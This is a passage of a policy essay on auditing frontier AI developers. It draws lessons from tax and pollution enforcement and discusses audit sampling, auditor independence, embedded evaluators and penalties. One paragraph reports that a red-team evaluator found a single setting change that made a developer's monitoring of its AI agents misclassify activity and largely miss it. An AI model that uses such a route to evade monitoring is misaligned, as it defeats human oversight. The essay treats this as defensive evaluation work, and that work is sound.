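An agency can also use a taxpayer's record. In a 1984 paper, Joseph Greenberg proposed sorting taxpayers into three groups. The agency rarely audits the first group. Anyone it catches evading moves to a second group, which it audits more often, and anyone it catches again moves to a third, which it audits every year from then on. Hardly anyone wants to risk ending up in the third group, so the agency can hold down evasion with few audits.

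Winston Harrington applied a similar idea to pollution in 1988 and found that it can work even when fines are too small to deter anyone. Suppose gaming saves a developer $10 million a year and the highest fine is $8 million. Gaming would pay even if the regulator audited every developer every year and always caught it. Now suppose the regulator does the following:

- It audits developers in good standing with a probability of 50% each year. It doesn't fine those it catches, but puts them on a watch list.
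- It audits developers on the list every year and fines them $8 million if they are still gaming. One clean audit takes a developer off the list.

A listed developer that keeps gaming loses $8 million every year. If it tests honestly instead, it gives up $10 million for one year and then returns to good standing, where it can game for two years on average before the next audit catches it. Spread over those three years, the cost is about $3.3 million a year, so the developer tests honestly whenever it is on the list.

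The regulator gets honest testing one year in three, with fewer audits than an annual schedule, which would have achieved nothing. But the developer still games its tests in the other two years. That may be tolerable for moderate pollution, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Escalation makes a limited fine more effective, but it can't fully replace an adequate one.

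### Evidence from taxpayers and factories

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party also reports to the agency, as employers do with wages, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most income in Denmark. Both the audits and the letters affected the self-reported income people declared the following year, but neither affected the income that third parties reported. Higher tax rates also increased evasion, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour.

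This helps explain why people pay more tax than the 1972 model predicts. Many of them have little opportunity to cheat, because the agency already has the figures.

A regulator can sort a developer's claims by how easily outsiders can confirm them. A cloud provider's invoices can confirm how much compute a training run used, and an outside evaluator may have its own score on a similar test. Nobody outside the company can easily confirm how hard its engineers tried to elicit a capability, which runs they threw away, or whether they tested the final version. Those claims deserve most of the auditors' time. Having a third party report this information instead would also help. For instance, the test software could send its logs straight to the regulator.

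Random audits changed what Danes declared, but extra random inspections had little effect on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits. It inspected the other 479 as usual.

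The treatment plants got more than twice as many inspections as the others but complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting was the reason, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator targeted. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

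Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's choices and used it to compare targeted inspections with random ones. The inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This figure comes from a simulation, although the experiment supplied the key numbers. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

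A new AI regulator would start with less information than Gujarat's inspectors, who could return to the same plants year after year. Its early guesses about which claims are doubtful may be little better than chance, so it should rely more on random checks at first and shift towards targeted ones as it learns. Inspectors also have to report their findings honestly, and another experiment in Gujarat showed that this depends partly on who pays them.

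### Escalating scrutiny

The EPA, which Volkswagen deceived, inspects repeat offenders more often and fines them more heavily, much as Harrington suggested. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how it enforced air pollution rules at 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a "violator", and one with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". High priority violators face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and they keep that status until they have resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

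Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that entered high priority status in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. The next year it had a minor release and was fined twice as much as it had been for similar releases before. Scrutiny stayed high until the refinery had made two separate investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution. It returned to normal status in 2013.

Most plants never needed this scrutiny, since 88.4% complied throughout the period and only 4.2% were ever high priority violators. High priority violators made a major investment in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for ordinary violators. Scrutiny may not explain all of that difference, because plants with worse problems have more to fix.

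To separate the two, Blundell and colleagues estimated what inspections, fines and investments cost the plants, and simulated how the plants would behave if the EPA ignored their records. Pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage the same, the EPA would have to impose 519% more in fines. These large effects depend on the assumption that plants weigh future costs as they do in the model. The EPA also had a hundred thousand plants to rank, and a regulator with a dozen developers gains less from sorting them by their records.

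### Monitoring on a known schedule

Most US monitors for particulate pollution (fine dust and soot) don't run every day. Many run one day in six, and the EPA publishes the whole year's calendar in advance. A site on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring, so the schedule saves about $12 million a year across some 600 sites.

Some air pollution monitors run only one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on days they ran and days they didn't. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Nothing in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, and the gap didn't appear around monitors that ran every day. It also disappeared once a monitor had closed.

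The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. Polluters, or the officials who depended on the results, seem to have made the effort only when the county was at risk of exceeding the limit.

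Zou also found that local governments may have helped. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. Each warning may have been justified by itself. The pattern is visible only because the satellite and the warning records also cover unmonitored days.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for updated assessments of the most capable models every six months, and Illinois will require a yearly audit. If a developer knows auditors will arrive in March, it can put its best engineers on elicitation in February and move them back to product work in April. The tests the auditors sample would then be unusually good, and the September tests could be poor without anyone noticing.

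### Why enforcers also audit at random

Random inspections are useful even if targeted ones are three times as effective, because an enforcer who audits only suspicious cases learns only about the kinds of cheating it already suspects. If cheating spreads among returns that look innocent, those audits will miss it, and the records from past audits will keep pointing to the old targets.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore audits a random sample of tax returns for research, in addition to the returns it targets. It uses the random audits to measure how much tax people fail to pay overall, which policymakers need to know, and to improve its targeting. But many of the people audited at random owe nothing more.

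Peter Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS on choosing audits that both recover money and measure non-compliance, using several years of anonymised audit data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) treats this as a bandit problem, in which the agency divides its audits between taxpayers who probably owe a lot and those it knows little about. The method recovers about as much money as approaches that only pursue revenue, while giving an unbiased estimate of non-compliance in the whole population. This makes the estimate noisier, but the agency can choose how much noise to accept.

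A simplified example shows where the noise comes from. Suppose a regulator has 100 claims to consider and 20 look risky. It gives each risky claim a 50% chance of selection and each of the other 80 a 10% chance, so it checks about 18. It finds three false claims among the risky ones and one among the rest. Each risky claim it checked represents two, and each of the others represents ten, so the estimated total is 16 false claims (3 × 2 + 1 × 10), 10 of which come from a single finding.

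Without the random checks on ordinary-looking claims, the regulator would have known only about the risky group and estimated six. But more than half of the full estimate comes from a single finding in those checks. If they had missed that claim, the estimate would have been six, and if they had found one more, it would have been 26. The calculation also requires that every claim have some chance of selection and that the regulator record that chance, so it can't be done if an inspector picks claims "more or less at random".

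Random checks are also useful because developers can't predict them. This matters more for AI than for ordinary taxpayers, because frontier developers employ people who could work out a targeting rule from a few years of audits and arrange their reports around it.

### Auditing a handful of developers

Unlike the IRS, which has to choose among millions of returns, an AI regulator can audit every frontier developer each year. It still has to choose which of each developer's claims, tests and model versions to examine.

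A material claim is one that could change a model's classification if it were false. It might be a score, a statement that testers used the same version as customers, or an assurance that the log includes every run. Suppose a developer's report makes 40 such claims and four of them are gamed. If an auditor checks ten at random, the chance of missing all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

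Each fraction is the chance that one more gamed claim is among the 30 the auditor leaves out. So the auditor has a 70% chance of selecting at least one gamed claim. The table covers other cases.

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Four gamed | Two gamed | One gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 76% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 94% | 75% |

Sampling is good at catching widespread gaming but bad at catching a single false claim. To have a 95% chance of selecting one gamed claim among 40, the auditor would have to check 38. A developer that understands this will game as few claims as possible, and one may be enough to keep the model below the threshold.

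The real chances could be higher or lower than these. One trick often makes several claims false, which makes detection easier. For example, testing a weaker version of a model lowers its score on every test. But a check can miss a gamed claim. If each check works 60% of the time, the 70% in the table falls to 49%. A false claim may also be an honest mistake, and selection alone doesn't help auditors tell mistakes from gaming.

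Repeating the audit every year raises the chance of selecting a gamed claim. If a developer games one claim a year and the auditor checks ten claims at random each time, the auditor has a 76% chance of selecting a gamed claim at least once in five years. This might deter a company that expects to be around for a long time. But the audit may come too late if the false claim in the first year concerned a dangerous model that is already on sale.

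The developer also has some control over the list of claims. If it pads the report with 40 more claims that are true and easy to verify, ten random checks will select at least one of the four gamed claims only 42% of the time. Checking a fixed share of the claims mostly solves this, because 20 checks out of 80 bring the chance back to 69%. An even simpler solution would be for the regulator to write the list of claims that every report must contain.

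Models and test runs missing from the list are a more serious problem, because no sample can include them. One of the two models in the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so a list of commercial products would have left it out. The regulator should require a list of all advanced models, including those used only internally, and compare it with records that the developer didn't write for the audit. If the cloud invoices show 30% more computing than the listed training runs can account for, the auditor should find out what the extra computing was used for.

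Checks also differ in cost. Software can compare a log with a report in minutes, while repeating a large test might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An auditor can run the cheap checks on all 40 claims and needs to choose among the claims only for the expensive checks.

### A selection plan

Suppose that eight of the 40 claims say a model falls just below a threshold. The regulator could run those expensive checks on all eight every time and on six of the other 32, chosen at random, for 14 in total. If the developer has gamed only one claim, this plan is certain to check it if it is one of the eight, and has a 19% chance of checking it otherwise. Choosing all 14 at random from the full list would give a 35% chance in either case.

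The plan therefore beats a pure lottery if the gamed claim is more than 20% likely to be one of the eight, since they make up 20% of the list. That seems very likely, because a little under-elicitation can change the result near a threshold, and developers usually have nothing to gain from gaming a claim far from one.

**Rule-outs close to a threshold.** The regulator has to define "close". It could check every case where the upper limit of the model's estimated ability, after an allowance for better elicitation, is within 10 percentage points of the threshold. With a threshold of 40%, it would check a model with an upper limit of 36% but not one with an upper limit of 25%.

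If the regulator checks only near misses, a developer that is going to understate a score anyway can escape the check by understating it a bit more. Reinganum and Wilde's rule doesn't have this weakness, because it audits the lowest reports. So the regulator should also predict each score from the model's general abilities, as an examiner would when checking a low score, and check any rule-out where the prediction is close to or above the threshold. If the prediction is 44%, a reported 15% would lead to a check even though it is far below the threshold.

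Predictions will be poor for a new developer or an unusual model. A developer could also hold down the general scores that the prediction is based on, but it has a reason to keep them high because it advertises them to customers. To avoid creating a new notch at 10 points, the chance of a check could fall gradually with distance from the threshold until it reaches the rate for ordinary claims.

The regulator should choose a random share of the developer's claims to audit, and do so only after the developer has filed its report. The developer should not learn which claims it picked until inspectors ask for the records. Otherwise the developer can fix those claims and leave the rest.

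Unannounced checks are easier for AI models than for air quality, because a developer can keep a copy of a model it used in the past, while past air can't be measured unless a monitor was running at the time. A regulator could require developers to save and fingerprint each version they use, then pick past dates at random. For each date, the auditor would test the version in use that day and read the test records from that week. The developer can't prepare for a date that has already passed. This fails if copies go missing, so a missing copy should count as an unexplained error. Storing old models also creates a risk of theft.

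Any fixed pattern will make random audits less effective. If inspectors never come in December or during a launch, or never audit the same claim two years running, developers will know when they are safe from a check. In laboratory experiments on tax, people often cheat more right after an audit, apparently because they think another one is unlikely. The regulator should draw each sample independently, so that a developer can face a second check a week after the first.

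A regulator is also more likely to cut the random share than any other part. Most random checks will find nothing, and a manager short of staff will be tempted to replace them with checks on more promising cases. Writing a minimum number of random checks into the regulator's rules would prevent this. Even clean results are useful, because they are the only evidence of whether the targeting is missing something.

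After a developer makes errors, the regulator should check more of its ordinary claims. It should check every rule-out close to a threshold whatever the developer's record, so that a company can't build trust with unimportant claims and use it to avoid a check on an important one.

| Developer's record | Close rule-outs checked | Other claims checked | Chance of selecting one gamed claim among the others |
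|---|---|---|---|
| No unexplained material error | 8 of 8 | 6 of 32 | 19% |
| One unexplained material error | 8 of 8 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Repeated or concealed errors | 8 of 8 | 32 of 32 | 100% |

The trigger for escalation should allow for mistakes in honest reports. If 5% of an honest developer's claims contain a minor error, checking 14 claims will turn up at least one error about half the time. Only errors that could have changed a classification and that the developer can't explain should count. A developer that finds and reports its own mistake should get better treatment than one that waits for an auditor to find it. Otherwise, the threat of escalation will discourage companies from looking for mistakes.

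Escalation can also trap a developer at the top level. More checks find more errors, so a developer there will appear to get worse even if its error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate is 5%, a regulator will find an average of 0.7 errors in 14 checks and two in 40. The regulator should compare rates instead of counts, and let a developer return to the normal level after, say, two assessments without a material error. The EPA's high priority violators could face the same trap, since additional inspections might uncover new violations that they had to resolve before leaving that category.

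A company might try to escape a bad record by moving its research to a new subsidiary or partner, so the record should follow the research team and the models as well as the legal entity.

Several developers may also make errors at the same time, because many use the same public benchmarks and test software. One fault in a shared tool could move half the industry up a level in the same month. A regulator with staff for 14 expensive checks per report would then need to do 24 or 40 per report at several companies. It could treat a shared fault as one error and ask everyone to rerun the affected test, but it would still need auditors it can call on at short notice.

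## Choosing and paying the auditors

If a developer hires and pays its own auditor, it can hire a different one after a bad report. Other developers will also learn which auditors are easy to please. An auditor can keep its clients without lying, by giving them the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it often is near a threshold.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors in many fields, including financial accounting. Researchers tested an alternative in Gujarat, alongside the experiment with extra factory inspections.

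### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured its pollution. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

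Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that reported paying anything paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator changed this system for two years. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules:

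- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
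- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without the auditors' knowledge. In 29% of cases there, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

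Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

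Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They also think the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor as easily as a badly paid one. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random will skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, but that evidence doesn't come from the experiment's randomization.

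About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules didn't noticeably change that. The results may not carry over to other industries. But Gujarat's old rules included qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and auditors still filed false reports. An AI law that relies on those safeguards alone could also end up with false reports.

### How AI audits compare

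From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit, the first such requirement in any American state. The developer hires the auditor, which must be independent and have technical expertise in frontier model safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains each deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

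This is close to Gujarat's old system. The auditor has to be competent, but it works for the company it audits, and Levi and colleagues describe no central fund, back-checks or pay for accuracy. Publication is an improvement because other experts can criticise a weak audit, but only if the redacted copy shows how the auditor reached its conclusion.

Illinois already has part of what it needs for central payment, because the agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. If legislators also let it spend such fees on audits, the agency could assign the auditors and pay them from a shared fund. Ten developers each paying $2 million a year would provide $20 million annually.

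The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, and each developer chooses its own evaluator. A developer can skip external testing if its model qualifies as "similarly safe", or if it started looking early for a qualified evaluator but couldn't appoint one.

The European Commission has stronger powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer has complied if its documents leave that unclear. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these powers with fines. The AI Office could provide the back-checks that the Code lacks by repeating some of the tests that developers' chosen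 evaluators have run.

Most outside reviews so far have been voluntary, and developers decide which model a review covers and what the reviewers see. A company can decline a review, as Anthropic did with the UK's AI Security Institute in September, or invite reviewers only when it expects a good result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Is there a back-check? | Does pay depend on accuracy? |
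|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | Central fund | Yes, for 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | None described | No |
| EU Code | Developer | Usually the developer | Only if the AI Office decides to test | No |
| AI Office's own evaluations | Commission | Public funds | They can serve as one | No |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Developer and METR by agreement | METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | No second outside team | No |

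### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI

A regulator could assign auditors at random even from a short list. With four qualified teams, a developer would have a one in four chance of getting the one it would have chosen. The developer could object to a team with a conflict of interest or poor security, but the regulator would rule on the objection, because an unrestricted veto would let developers exclude the strictest team.

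Back-checks are harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap in either direction was suspicious. But a capability test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose an auditor reports that a model solves 24% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test. If a second team gets 36% on the same budget, the auditor missed something important. If the second team gets 18%, it may have done a worse job.

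An auditor's pay for accuracy should depend on whether someone else can get a higher score from the same model. Auditors might then exaggerate what the model can do, so the regulator should count only successes that another team can reproduce from the records. An auditor would then earn the most by finding as much real ability as possible, which is the opposite of what a developer near a threshold would want from an auditor it hired.

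The back-checkers also need to be independent of the auditors. If four companies take turns checking each other, each has a reason to go easy on the others. The colleges that did Gujarat's back-checks could never audit the plants in the experiment. Government institutes could do the back-checks for AI, provided they don't also compete for audit contracts.

### What METR could see and publish

A developer can influence an auditor without paying it, as METR's autumn 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows. METR took no money from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the company gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

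METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw far more than outside evaluators normally do. According to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they saw data on each main stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

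Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Evidence | Did METR see it? | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index | Yes | Estimates and ranges |
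| Key intermediate measures of progress | Yes | A description of what Anthropic redacted |
| Estimates of progress in training methods | Yes | A description of what Anthropic redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | A description of what Anthropic redacted |
| How Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety | No, Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | A statement that Anthropic had dropped the check |

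Despite the redactions, METR published the inconvenient finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own threshold. But readers couldn't repeat the analysis or judge whether another expert would have read the hidden evidence differently, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than it would if the data were public.

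METR disclosed threats to that independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an auditor that works for free can lose its access, so a regulator that assigns and pays auditors must also give them a legal right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

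The terms have varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the company had removed. The February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. If the terms were standard, readers would know what a review covered without studying each agreement.

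Even a House of Commons committee had trouble getting the full November report. Its chair wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company would not provide the unredacted version, again citing commercial sensitivity. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason to keep something from the public isn't a reason to keep it from a committee.

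Byrne's distinction is sound, as long as the recipient can keep a secret. Publishing a method for training models faster could do harm, and a company can reasonably want to keep it from competitors. Neither reason justifies withholding it from a regulator with secure premises and staff who face penalties for leaks. The law should give the regulator access to the unredacted report and let it decide whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

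### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this approach, in a paper led by the research group GovAI.

In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the systems misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

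Embedded evaluators could also help with threshold decisions by looking at test runs that a developer had thrown away and comparing how many engineers worked on safety tests with how many worked on a product launch. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, they could have read how OpenAI's staff understood the safeguards requirement before the company had a model that triggered it.

Charnock and colleagues focus on different risks, which come from a developer's own use of AI. They recommend starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict them, and whether models have aims their developers didn't intend. A regulator that wants evaluators to check threshold decisions should say so in their terms of reference.

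The paper recommends that evaluators be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer should give them whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should have to explain. Evaluators should have the final say over the text and disclose whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. They should take serious concerns to the company's board and, if other mechanisms fail, to the government.

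The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings, as a way to make companies more willing to take part. These may be reasonable for a first trial, but they would defeat the purpose of a threshold audit because the developer could suppress the reports the public most needs to see. Disclosing that a review took place would help a little, since people would wonder why no findings followed.

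Industry leaders now support some version of the idea:

- **Anthropic** committed itself in September to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive made a similar commitment afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators for the company. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation.
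- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, would put the practice into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles, which include testing and auditing as well as embedded evaluators.
- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, which Anthropic signed in September, contains a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

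A law would be much stronger than a pledge because companies couldn't withdraw from it when a review went badly, and it would also bind companies that never volunteered. The Accord's pledge covers more companies than Anthropic's promise. But a company can "partner" with an evaluator it has chosen and paid, so the conflict of interest remains.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

**Capture** means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

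METR's published findings count against the claim that it simply does what Anthropic wants. In May 2026 it found the company's evidence for a low-risk conclusion inadequate, and in November it questioned the August threshold decision. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Two months after the essay appeared, METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check on its use of computing, and METR could not make the company keep it.

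Other industries limit capture by rotating inspectors and restricting the jobs they can take. In the US, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotation is difficult when there are few experts, and each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator's coworkers outside the company could review the findings instead. In Gujarat, a rotation rule didn't prevent false reports, which suggests using such measures in addition to changing who chooses and pays the auditors.

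**Secrecy** worries both developers and the public. Evaluators inside a company will overhear things unrelated to their work, and some may later work for a competitor. Developers can limit this risk with company laptops, activity logs and rules against taking copies away. Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a litigant might similarly seek an AI evaluator's report.

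The public worries that developers will redact too much. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, Amodei's September proposal would let companies redact material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged or a security risk, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This limit is useful, but it might not have changed the November report, since Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as the reason for the redactions in it. Someone other than the developer has to decide whether a claim of sensitivity is justified.

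Cost is a weaker objection. If METR's autumn team cost $400,000 per person per year, its eleven weeks at Anthropic cost about $210,000. Computing can cost more than staff. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their planned two days on site also grew to six. These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue but large for a nonprofit, so evaluators who have to pay for their own computing will do shallower work.

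The **shortage of qualified evaluators** is more serious. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Placing two evaluators at each of the twelve companies with published frameworks would take 24 people, and teams the size of METR's would take 30. That isn't many, but they need to understand frontier training well enough to challenge the developers' engineers, and the developers would like to hire them. Evaluators who move into developers' offices also have less time to test models before release.

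Large consulting firms could supply staff faster, but many also sell AI services, so a regulator would have to check whether they do business with the developers they assess. Central funding would help nonprofits and government institutes hire. Until then, a regulator should assign its best evaluators to cases where a model is judged to fall just below a threshold, instead of spreading them evenly.

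### Who would set the standards

Illinois wants auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for judging whether a model is dangerous. One option is an industry standards body that would approve auditors, define the minimum access they need, and discipline those who do poor work. The AI Evaluator Forum has begun by setting minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. Under these conditions, evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties with the developer and payments that depend on the result.

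Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress rejected mandatory rotation of audit firms even though three former heads of the securities regulator supported it.

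An industry body could draw on developers' expertise and revise its standards faster than a legislature can. But developers could dominate it, because they employ most of the experts and could supply most of its funding. They might then write standards that their existing tests meet. Most of the body's members should have no financial interest in any developer, and a government agency should be able to overrule it.

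Standards may also come too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. An official-looking audit could make an expert's guess seem like an established fact. Cotra would rather companies published more of the evidence, so that other researchers can work out better methods.

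This objection is strongest when an auditor has to judge how dangerous a model is. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised on the right version of the model is much closer to ordinary auditing and can begin now.

### A checklist for judging an audit

A developer can follow its framework exactly and still make the wrong threshold decision, for instance because the framework prescribes weak tests. It can also make the right decision despite breaking its framework. An audit report should therefore make clear whether it covers compliance, the threshold decision or both. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, which includes the duty to follow the framework. In its November review, METR assessed whether Anthropic's threshold decision was right.

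Auditors also need to judge the developer's reasoning separately from its conclusion. In May, for example, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. If METR had reported only that it agreed, it would have hidden the weakness in the argument, and the same argument might have led to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

| What to check | Audit of whether the developer followed its framework | Audit of whether the threshold decision was right |
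|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The regulator assigns the auditor | The regulator assigns a team that has shown it can elicit capabilities from frontier models |
| Payment | A fixed fee from a central fund that covers the full cost | The same, plus a computing budget that matches the misuser in the threat model |
| Skills | Auditing, law and enough technical knowledge to read test logs | Elicitation, statistics and expertise in the danger, such as virology |
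| Access | The framework and its earlier versions, internal decisions, staff and records of every test run | All of these, plus the deployed model, a version without refusals and the right to run new tests |
| Back-check | Another auditor re-examines a random sample of claims | Another team tries to beat the score |
| Conclusion | Each breach, and each unclear passage that the developer read in its own favour | Whether the evidence rules out a crossing, with a range and the main doubts |
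| Publication | Almost everything, since little of it should be dangerous | The conclusion and a description of each important redaction, with the full report going to the regulator |
| Early end to the audit | Only with the regulator's consent and a public explanation | The same, and the developer can't rely on its rule-out until another team has finished the work |

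## Setting penalties and rewarding self-reports

Even a perfect audit won't deter gaming if a developer that gets caught pays less than it gained. The fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, has to exceed the gain. American fines for breaking frontier AI laws are far too small for that, while Europe's might be large enough.

### What the fines are worth

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same limits as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the EU, *Article 101* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows fines of up to 3% of a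 company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

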